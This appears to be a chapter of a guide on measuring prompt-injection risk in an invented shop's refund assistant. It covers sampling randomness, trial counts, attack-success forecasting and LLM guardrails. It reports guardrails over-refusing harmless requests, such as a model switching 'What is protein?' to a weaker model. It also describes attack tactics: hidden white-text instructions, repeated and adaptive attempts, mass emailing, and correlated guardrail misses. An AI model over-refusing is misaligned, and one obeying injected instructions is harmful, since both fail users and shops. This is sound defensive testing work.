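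*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) isolated the effect of batching by comparing answers to the same prompt under different batch conditions. All tests used greedy decoding, so sampling could not explain a change. In the first experiment, with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 to be real changes of behaviour. In most of the others, the scorer had misread a refusal that used different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

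Kadadekar also retested 55 cases that the scorer had marked as flipped. With the ordinary version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, 22 flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels, none flipped and no text changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused these flips, though the test covered only one type of chip and one version of the software. Because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped, 22 out of 55 is not a flip rate for ordinary prompts.

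An automatically scored extension to 15 models found that batching flipped a model's decision to comply or refuse at rates between 0% and 2.39%. There were 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching did not generally make the models less safe. The models whose wording changed most under batching also flipped their decisions most often.

Larsen's 7.8% and Kadadekar's 0.16% differ by a factor of about 50, but they are not directly comparable because the studies used different methods. Larsen looked for any disagreement among five answers, used only harmful requests, counted partial compliance separately and relied on an automatic judge. Kadadekar compared answers in pairs and removed scoring errors by hand, with only one reviewer. The rise within Larsen's own results, from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0, is a fairer guide to the effect of sampling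 because the serving software and the judge stayed the same.

For a tester, sampling is a more important source of randomness than rounding whenever the temperature is above zero. Rounding also affects sampled text, as Fu and colleagues point out, but mostly by slightly changing the probabilities of outcomes that were already uncertain. If the shop's supplier eliminated all rounding differences, the white-text email would still succeed in about 5% of trials. Rounding matters most to a tester who tests at temperature zero and takes a single failed attack as proof that the attack always fails.

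Neither study tested prompt injection. Both used small models and mostly direct requests, so their percentages do not predict how often an agent built on a leading model would change its decision about a refund.

### Why the tester cannot switch the randomness off

Temperature and seed are settings in the request that the shop's code sends to the model's supplier. A customer's email reaches the model as part of the text and cannot change these settings, so writing "use temperature zero" in the email only adds a few tokens. A black-box tester usually cannot see the settings, so the tester does not know which row of odds applies.

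Even the shop's developers may have no control over these settings. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many suppliers' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and a similar setting called top-k. OpenRouter gives the same warning for Claude Opus 4.7. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) also points out the change to developers.

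Some suppliers let developers set a seed but don't promise identical results. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes the outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when the seed and all other settings match. OpenAI also supplies a fingerprint that identifies its server configuration, which may change a few times a year, and notes that answers can differ even when the fingerprint stays the same. Microsoft calls such differences "not uncommon" in its documentation. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the company is phasing out the seed setting in one interface and does not offer it in another.

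A shop that runs an open model on its own machines could avoid these limits by giving the tester a copy of the refund assistant with the temperature at zero and batch-invariant kernels. If the tester also reset the order and the rest of the data before each trial, each attack would give the same result every time, so one trial per attack would be enough. However, that result might not hold for the deployed assistant, which runs at temperature 1. In the two-option case, the deployed assistant complies once in 56 attempts, but the copy always refuses.

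Howard and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 14.5% to 38%. A test of the greedy copy would have missed all of these answers. Some of the prompts were harmless requests that the models had refused unnecessarily, so these figures overstate the number of dangerous answers.

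The copy can also make the assistant look worse than it is. If compliance scores slightly higher than refusal, the copy complies every time, while the deployed assistant refuses in nearly half of the trials.

A better test copy of the application would keep the production temperature, use a different seed for each trial, and record each seed. The results would then vary much as they do in production, and a developer could replay any trial in which money left the account. With a fixed seed, every trial uses the same sequence of random draws. If the first trial ends in a refusal, 20 repetitions will show 20 refusals and provide no more information than one.

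Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic and seeded runs for this kind of diagnosis. If a developer changes one sentence of the instructions and holds everything else fixed, the change must have caused any difference in the result. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the deployed system's batch settings and kernels, since other settings can give different answers. An attacker sends the white-text email to the deployed assistant, which samples a new response on each attempt. To estimate the shop's risk, the tester needs many trials on that system, or on a copy that samples the same way.

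## How many times an attack must be repeated

The number of trials a tester needs depends on how rare a success the shop wants the test to catch. The calculation is short if every trial has the same probability of success, *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect another. A single trial fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

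1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The white-text email succeeds in 5% of trials. A tester who sends it 10 times has a 40% chance of seeing a wrongful refund, and one who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance. To find the number of trials that gives a chosen chance *C*, set the formula equal to *C* and solve for *K*:

*K* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

If the email works 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4. If it works only 1% of the time, the tester needs 299. The number of trials is approximately 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts therefore requires about 3,000 trials for the same 95% chance, and each trial needs a new order, a new customer account and a check of the outcome.

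The same formula applies to the attacker, who may be able to make more attempts than the tester. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, a tester who runs 100 trials has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the tester sends a different email 100 times and the shop never pays. The rate could be zero, but it could also be 1%, since an attack with that rate fails 100 times in a row in 37% of tests. To find which rates the result makes implausible, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. With *n* trials,

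(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 2.95%. Statisticians often approximate this limit as 3/*n* for *n* trials, the "rule of three". The limit is 13.9% after 20 trials without a success, 1.0% after 300, and 0.3% after 1,000.

The limit means that if the success rate were above 3%, fewer than 5% of 100-trial tests would record no successes. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3%, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the judge did not overlook a success. For a shop that receives 1,000 such emails a year, a 3% rate would mean about 30 wrongful refunds, so 100 trials without a success may not be very reassuring.

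### When attacks differ in how often they work

A test usually covers many attack goals, such as obtaining a refund for a parcel that arrived safely or learning another customer's address. Testers often summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals achieved. ASR@N is the share achieved at least once when each goal is attempted *N* times.

Two applications with the same one-trial rate can have very different ASR@N. For example, suppose each is tested on 20 goals. In the first, every goal succeeds in 5% of trials. In the second, one goal always succeeds and the other 19 never do. Both have a one-trial rate of 5%, but after 59 trials per goal the expected ASR is 95% for the first and 5% for the second. For a given average, ASR@N is highest when all goals have the same rate. Any differences between goals lower it, because more of the average then comes from easy goals,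 which succeed within a few trials and gain nothing from more.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, with a shape set by two positive numbers, *α* and *β*. The average success rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and a small *α* means that many goals have rates close to zero. A goal with rate *θ* survives *N* trials with probability (1 − *θ*)^*N*. Averaging this over the curve gives

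ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *N*)] / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. The fraction is also equal to a product of *N* simpler ones:

*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *N* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *N* − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next trial fails on a goal, given that all earlier trials on it failed. With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, the first trial fails with probability 4/4.4, or 90.9%, and succeeds 9.1% of the time. After 100 failed trials on a goal, the next one succeeds only 0.4% of the time, because the goals that remain are mostly hard ones.

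| Trials per goal | ASR, Beta model | ASR if every goal had a rate of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.9% |

When *N* is large, the share of surviving goals shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−*α*. With *α* = 0.4, running ten times as many trials cuts that share by a factor of about 2.5, from 26% at 100 trials to 11% at 1,000.

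To fit the model, a tester runs *n* trials on each goal, counts the successes, and chooses the *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. A simpler method would use each goal's observed rate directly, but it treats a goal with no successes in 100 trials as impossible. Feng and colleagues avoid this error, and their preferred forecast starts from the ASR already measured at *n* trials:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

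They tested it on 159 harmful requests, with three jailbreak methods, two models and two automatic judges. Using 100 trials per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 trials with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The largest error was about 6 points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% actual). They also found that which jailbreak method works better can depend on the number of trials. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request worked less often on the first attempt than a trained attack model, but had overtaken it by the 15th.

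The fitted values describe one set of goals with one attack method, model and judge, so a tester has to fit them again if any of these changes. The basic model also implies that repeated attacks eventually achieve every goal, which is wrong when ordinary code blocks one. If the refund function rejects a second refund on the same order, no number of emails will produce one. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a share *π* of goals has a success rate of exactly zero and ASR@N levels off at 1 − *π*. However, a black-box tester cannot distinguish 100 failures on a blocked goal from 100 failures on a goal with a success rate of 1 in 10,000.

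The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker insists on one goal. Someone who will accept any wrongful refund can switch to another goal after each failure. Feng and colleagues show that if the attacker picks a goal at random each time, the simple formula applies again, with the average success rate as *p*. In the example above, 100 attempts then give a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success, compared with 73.6% for an attacker who keeps trying the same randomly chosen goal.

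### Forecasting rare failures from the worst inputs

The Beta model forecasts what happens when someone repeats attacks on known goals. Once the refund assistant is in use, it will also receive many emails that were not in the test, and a few of them may be far more dangerous than anything the tester sent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst of these inputs will be. They call the chance that an input produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

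1. Collect a sample of inputs from the same source as the future ones, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to inputs rarer than any in the sample.

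The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the plot in step 3 approximately straight.

In practice, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the shop's tester finds that 1 in 100 emails has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 emails should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

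Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

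A factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers don't adjust their requests to the model's answers. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual input can shift it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so longer-range forecasts extrapolate beyond their evidence.

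A black-box tester also has trouble with step 1. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which the shop's tester cannot see. The alternative is to sample many answers to each input, as the researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million answers in all, which is more refund emails than most testers could run through a shop.

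### Comparing one-trial and many-trial rates

The success rate depends so strongly on the number of attempts that two published rates may differ only because one study made more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study of Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. For its own jailbreak, the study collected 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and counted a success if the most harmful-looking answer passed the judge. For the rival, it collected one answer to each request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures do not show which jailbreak is better.

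Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the new method's sampling settings on two Llama 2 models, generating 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. As the temperature rose, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts climbed. Many requests that often succeeded at lower temperatures became less reliable at higher ones, while others that had almost never worked began to succeed occasionally.

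A higher temperature can raise the repeated-trial rate without changing the one-trial rate. In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, so the one-trial rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the first 20 succeed on 80% of attempts and the other 80 succeed on 5%. The one-trial rate is still 20%, but about 94% of the requests now succeed at least once in 49 attempts. A tester who measured only the one-trial rate would conclude that temperature made no difference.

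They also tried repetition without a jailbreak. At temperature 2, 83% of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may therefore have come from repeated attempts. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models will have different rates, but measured success depends on the number of attempts for any model that samples its answers.

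The mismatch is easy to overlook in a benchmark that compares several attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a comparison in which one attack was allowed five searches of up to five rounds each, while the other asked for one answer to each attack prompt. A follow-up experiment limited both attacks to five candidate answers per goal.

Sometimes a reader can at least work out a range for the one-trial rate. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents four times on each risky task and counted the task as compromised if any run caused harm. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code program was compromised on 20.9% of tasks. Each compromised task had between one and four harmful runs, so the share of harmful runs must lie between 5.2% and 20.9%. An agent with a published one-trial rate of 10% could therefore be safer or less safe than this one.

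### What developers report for agents

Some developers now publish attack success rates for both one attempt and many. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that people found in a red-teaming competition. According to the Japanese aggregator TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, and it contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The table's last column applies the simple formula to the one-attempt rate.

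| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Forecast if all scenarios shared one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
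| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Repetition raised every rate considerably, but always by less than the simple formula predicts, which is expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The Beta model does not fit all the data either. The Decoder also reports a rate of 33.6% after ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.5. A Beta curve that matches the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100, well above the actual 63%. This may be because no attack in the pool worked on a good share of the scenarios, as in the extended model with unbreakable goals.

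Anthropic's tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had 200 attempts at each scenario, show these differences more directly. In 40 coding scenarios, 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded when the model could reason before acting. If every scenario had shared that rate, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in only 13. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In each of the other 13 computer-use scenarios, a success rate of up to 1.5% is still possible after 200 failed attempts.

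A safeguard can lower the share of attack attempts that succeed while raising the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. When Anthropic added a detector to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small may be due to chance. Still, a developer who published only one measure could describe the same experiment as a slight improvement or a slight decline, depending on which one it chose.

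The wording of a result does not always make clear which measure it uses. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic reports a 1.4% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the 1.4% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. A reader could easily make the mistake of comparing it with the 63% in the table, which is for the same model and number of attempts but uses a different measure and comes from a different test.

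Newer models have replaced all those in the table. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. As attack success rates fall, measuring them takes more trials. At a rate of 0.2% per attempt, a tester needs about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Trials that are not independent

All the formulas so far treat trials as independent. Trials that reuse a seed or an order number are not independent, nor are repeated attempts by the same person. In a large public competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that successes against three models began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. A likely reason is that participants had discovered effective strategies and were reusing them. An average over all attempts would overstate the risk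 before the discovery and understate it afterwards.

Resending one text also gives different results from varying the text, even if every trial uses a new seed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates this effect from tests of a small open model that was asked to summarise documents containing an injected command. With no defensive instruction in the prompt, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6% for varied prompts and 93.6% for one prompt sent repeatedly. Each text has its own success rate, so an attacker who keeps resending a weak one has the same low chance on every attempt. The 59 trials in the refund example therefore apply to only one email, and a reworded version might work much more often or not at all.

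### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can read the assistant's reply and use it to revise the next email. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much this helps in 1,024 web-browsing tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injection after each failure, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

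Some of that increase would have come from repetition alone. For GPT-5.5, the original rate was 0.49%. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on at most about 27% of tasks, since differences between tasks can only lower the figure. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 65%, so revising the attack must have helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66%, which repetition alone could have achieved. How much revision helps evidently depends on the target, and a tester cannot calculate it from trials with fixed emails.

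The number of attempts needed also depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested various models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with the defences outside the model switched off. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models broke none of the scenarios within 150 queries each. The rule of three would suggest that at most about 3% of similar scenarios were breakable, but that limit was valid only for those three attackers. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13% within 150 queries and 34% within 320.

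Kurakin and colleagues used harmless actions as attack goals, to separate a model's resistance to injected instructions from its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their success rates may therefore be higher than the rates for an attack that steals money.

### Limits on the number of attempts

The formulas also assume that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose the shop accepts three emails per customer per day. A tester with one account then needs 20 days to complete 59 trials. An attacker who gives up after the first day has a 14% chance of a refund. The shop can lift the limit for the tester, who then measures the success rate per attempt and works out separately how many attempts an attacker would get.

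Detection has a similar effect. Anthropic notes that its tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, because in reality repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught. If the shop notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then blocks the sender for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 5% and *d* = 20%, this is about 21%. Without detection, a patient attacker would succeed eventually.

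Both protections are weaker against an attacker who spreads the attempts across many targets. In the September card, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. If a thousand shops used the same assistant, one white-text email to each would produce about 50 refunds, and no shop would see more than one attempt.

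### Attacks that nobody tried

A test in which every attack fails puts an upper bound on the success rate of only the attacks that were tried, no matter how many times they were repeated. Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and NVISO describes a chatbot team that had this problem.

This affects how a tester should divide a limited number of trials. With 1,000 trials, the shop's tester could send 1,000 different emails once each, or about 17 emails 59 times each. If the emails vary in how often they work, the first plan is more likely to turn up at least one wrongful refund, because it does not use dozens of trials on emails that never work. But it gives almost no information about how often any particular email succeeds. A sensible compromise is to start with many different emails, then repeat the ones that worked or came close,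 such as those that led the assistant to look up an order it had no reason to open.

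## Guardrails that are themselves language models

The refund assistant has had no guardrails so far, and the white-text email succeeds in 5% of trials. Suppose the shop now adds two, one that checks each email before the main model reads it and one that checks what the main model writes. Both are small language models that return "safe" or "unsafe". Fewer attacks now end in a refund, but the tester learns less from each failed attack.

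### An email's path through the guarded assistant

When an email arrives, the shop's code passes it to the input guardrail along with a written policy on what counts as an attack. If the verdict is "unsafe", the code sends a stock reply saying that staff will be in touch, and the main model never receives the email. If the verdict is "safe", the code assembles the instructions, policy passages, order and email as before and calls the main model. The output guardrail then checks the result, which may be a reply or a request to use the refund tool. The code acts on the result only if this verdict is also "safe", and otherwise sends the customer the same stock reply.

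A guardrail can check only the text that the developer's code gives it. If the shop passed only the visible part of the email to the input guardrail but the whole email to the main model, the white text would never reach the guardrail. The output guardrail also needs context, because a request to refund £40 looks the same whether or not the customer has a valid claim.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the guardrails meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with weapons. Guardrails that read only the model's answer missed harmful answers that could be understood only alongside the question. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation and repeats its check as the model writes. Recruited attackers found 13 serious failures in about 695,000 attempts against the older pair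 of guardrails and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate.

A guardrail can pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch post for two versions of one model, explains that when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about a restricted subject, such as cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable model answers it. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, but if a shop built its assistant on such a model, its customers might never see the notice.

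### How a guardrail forms its verdict

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, present a small guardrail that works in a common way. It reads a policy and the message, then generates a single token as its verdict. Only the scores of two tokens matter, "safe" and "unsafe". If "unsafe" scores *d* points higher than "safe", softmax gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

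The guardrail flags the message if this probability is above 0.5, which is the same as picking the higher score.

A developer can also choose a different threshold. If "unsafe" scores one point lower than "safe", its probability is 0.27, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the additional, probably harmless requests that a cautious threshold blocks. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

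Developers often set the threshold by measuring refusals of ordinary messages. In most of its tests, Cunningham's team set it so that a guardrail flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) allowed their test systems to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider too high for most real applications. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding refusal rate.

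A fixed rule in the shop's code, such as one that sends every refund above £50 to a member of staff, gives the same result however the attacker words the email. But it treats a false claim for £40 the same as an honest one. A model-based guardrail responds to meaning as well as wording, so it can recognise a rephrased attack that a filter for known phrases would miss. As with the main model, though, nobody can tell from its weights which emails it will miss.

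### What a failed attack no longer reveals

If the tester sends the white-text email and gets the stock reply, either guardrail could have blocked the attack. If the tester gets an ordinary reply without a refund, the main model may not have followed the hidden instruction, or the refund function may have rejected the model's call. McKenzie and colleagues point out that when the input guardrail refuses a message, the tester can't see what the later layers would have done. Some interfaces show which layer blocked a request, but the shop's customers see only an email.

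An output guardrail can block the main model's refusal. Oblakov and colleagues held back one small test set until their guardrail was finished. The set contained 40 harmless replies in which a model had refused a request, and the guardrail flagged 22 of them. A tester who saw only the block might conclude that the guardrail had stopped a harmful answer.

This ambiguity can hide a weak model. If the main model obeys the email 5% of the time and each of the two guardrails independently misses it 30% of the time, 0.45% of trials end in a refund. A weaker model that obeys half the time would give the same figure behind guardrails that each miss 9.5%. A black-box test cannot distinguish the two systems, but the difference can matter when the guardrails stop working. Oblakov and colleagues note that a developer has to decide what happens when a guardrail is unavailable. A system that fails open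 lets everything through, and one that fails closed blocks everything. If the shop's system fails open while both guardrails are down, the attack's success rate rises to 5% with the first model and 50% with the second.

The guardrails add their own variation between trials. Even a guardrail that always picks the higher-scoring verdict can give different verdicts on the same borderline email, because rounding shifts the scores slightly. Oblakov's team ran the same weights through two sets of serving and testing software. One set-up wrongly flagged 475 of 3,599 harmless requests and missed 354 of 2,756 harmful ones, while the other wrongly flagged 500 and missed 339. More individual verdicts may have differed than these totals suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

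Developers also retrain guardrails while testing is under way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, but the same question later got a normal answer. By early July, Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced an August update that cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Anyone who tested a Fable 5 application in June therefore tested different guardrails from those in place in August.

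Finally, guardrails can end a test early. In the refund example, they flag about 71% of the tester's emails. If the shop suspends a customer after three flagged emails, each of the tester's accounts lasts for about four emails. The model's supplier may block the tester too. Anthropic lists penetration testing and red teaming among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, because the classifiers cannot determine whether the person has permission. The shop can exempt the tester from its own suspensions, but it may not be able to stop the supplier from blocking the tester.

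### How often guardrails make mistakes

Oblakov and colleagues compared fifteen guardrail models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, including their own, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The first six rows of the table show results on a Russian test set that they wrote and used during development. The disguised requests in that set have altered spelling, characters or phrasing.

| Test | Error | Lowest | Median | Highest | HiveTraceGuard-Pro |
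|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | False positives | 1% | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| Plain requests | False negatives | 5% | 13% | 43% | 5% |
| Disguised requests | False positives | 3% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Disguised requests | False negatives | 13% | 24% | 41% | 13% |
| Model replies | False positives | 0% | 1% | 18% | 3% |
| Model replies | False negatives | 16% | 42% | 69% | 16% |
| English prompt injections | False negatives | 10% | 21% | 34% | 12% |

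The invented miss rate of 30% for the shop's guardrails is within the range for English prompt injections, though above the median. That test contains only attacks, so a guardrail that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The figures for model replies are less precise, because only 61 of those replies were harmful.

The guardrail looks better on its developers' own test set than elsewhere. Across all nineteen groups of tests in the wider study, it wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless messages and missed 15.6% of harmful ones, compared with medians of 22.7% and 22.2% for all 35 guardrails in that study. On the developers' held-out test set, the false positive rate for replies was 56.3%, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on the two sets used during development. Many of these replies continued a role-play started by an attacker, so they may have looked more suspicious than ordinary ones. Still,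 a shop would be unwise to assume that a published error rate applies to its own emails.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most emails are legitimate. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, of which 10 are attacks. A guardrail with a 4% false positive rate and a 30% miss rate would catch 7 attacks and flag about 400 legitimate emails, so staff would find one attack in every 58 flagged emails. The shop would be tempted to raise the threshold.

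Some false positives come from superficial wording. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested fifteen models as guardrails for text, images, audio and video. It paired harmless images with harmless instructions whose phrasing is common in jailbreaks, such as a request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. On average, the models flagged 46% of these pairs. A guardrail called MultiGuard had flagged almost nothing with the ordinary questions from one of the image collections, but it flagged 84% with the suspicious phrasing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, the rate rose from 2% to 37%. Two versions of a guardrail called OmniGuard stayed at 2% and 3%.

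Wang and colleagues also replaced the entire content of text messages with a meaningless placeholder. MultiGuard still flagged 90% of the messages, while most of the other models flagged few or none.

The shop's guardrails could make similar mistakes. An honest customer who writes "please ignore my previous email and refund the second order instead" uses words that often appear in prompt injections. A tester should therefore include honest emails like this one, because a guardrail can score well on a test made up only of attacks by flagging suspicious words.

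### Why 665 trials may be too many or too few

For the white-text email to succeed, the input guardrail has to miss it, the model has to obey it, and the output guardrail has to miss the resulting refund request. If these events are independent, the probability of all three is

0.30 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0045, or 0.45%

The formula from the unguarded case now gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0045) = 664.2, so the tester needs 665 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund, up from 59. An attacker needs an average of 222 emails per refund, up from 20.

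The multiplication is valid only if a miss by one guardrail says nothing about whether the other will miss as well. If an email that gets past the first guardrail is also more likely to get past the second, the success rate is higher:

| Second guardrail's miss rate when the first has missed | Success rate | Trials for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 0.45% | 665 |
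| 60% | 0.90% | 332 |
| 100% (always miss together) | 1.50% | 199 |

Each guardrail misses 30% of attacks in every row, so testing the two separately would not reveal the difference. The main model may also share their weaknesses. In the worst case, both guardrails miss every email that the model would obey, and the success rate is 5%, the same as with no guardrails. In the best case, at least one guardrail catches each of those emails, and the rate is zero.

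A guardrail that "misses 30% of the time" might give a random verdict on each trial, or it might always miss the same 30% of emails and always catch the rest. In the second case, 9% of emails get past two independent guardrails. If the model obeys each email 5% of the time, a tester who sends 665 different emails still has a 95% chance of a refund, but one who sends the same email 665 times has only a 9% chance, because at least one guardrail probably blocks that email every time. An attacker who finds an email that gets past both guardrails is back to a 5% success rate and can keep using it.

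### Similar models miss similar attacks

Two guardrails are more likely to fail together if they share a base model, training data or written policy. Wang and colleagues tested harmful requests written in codes and ciphers. Four guardrails from two projects, all built on the 3-billion or 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, caught 0% of them. The 7-billion-parameter base model also caught 0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them. Combining any of those four guardrails would not have helped against these requests. The 3-billion-parameter base model caught 79%, but it also flagged most harmless messages, so it may not have been any better at decoding the requests.

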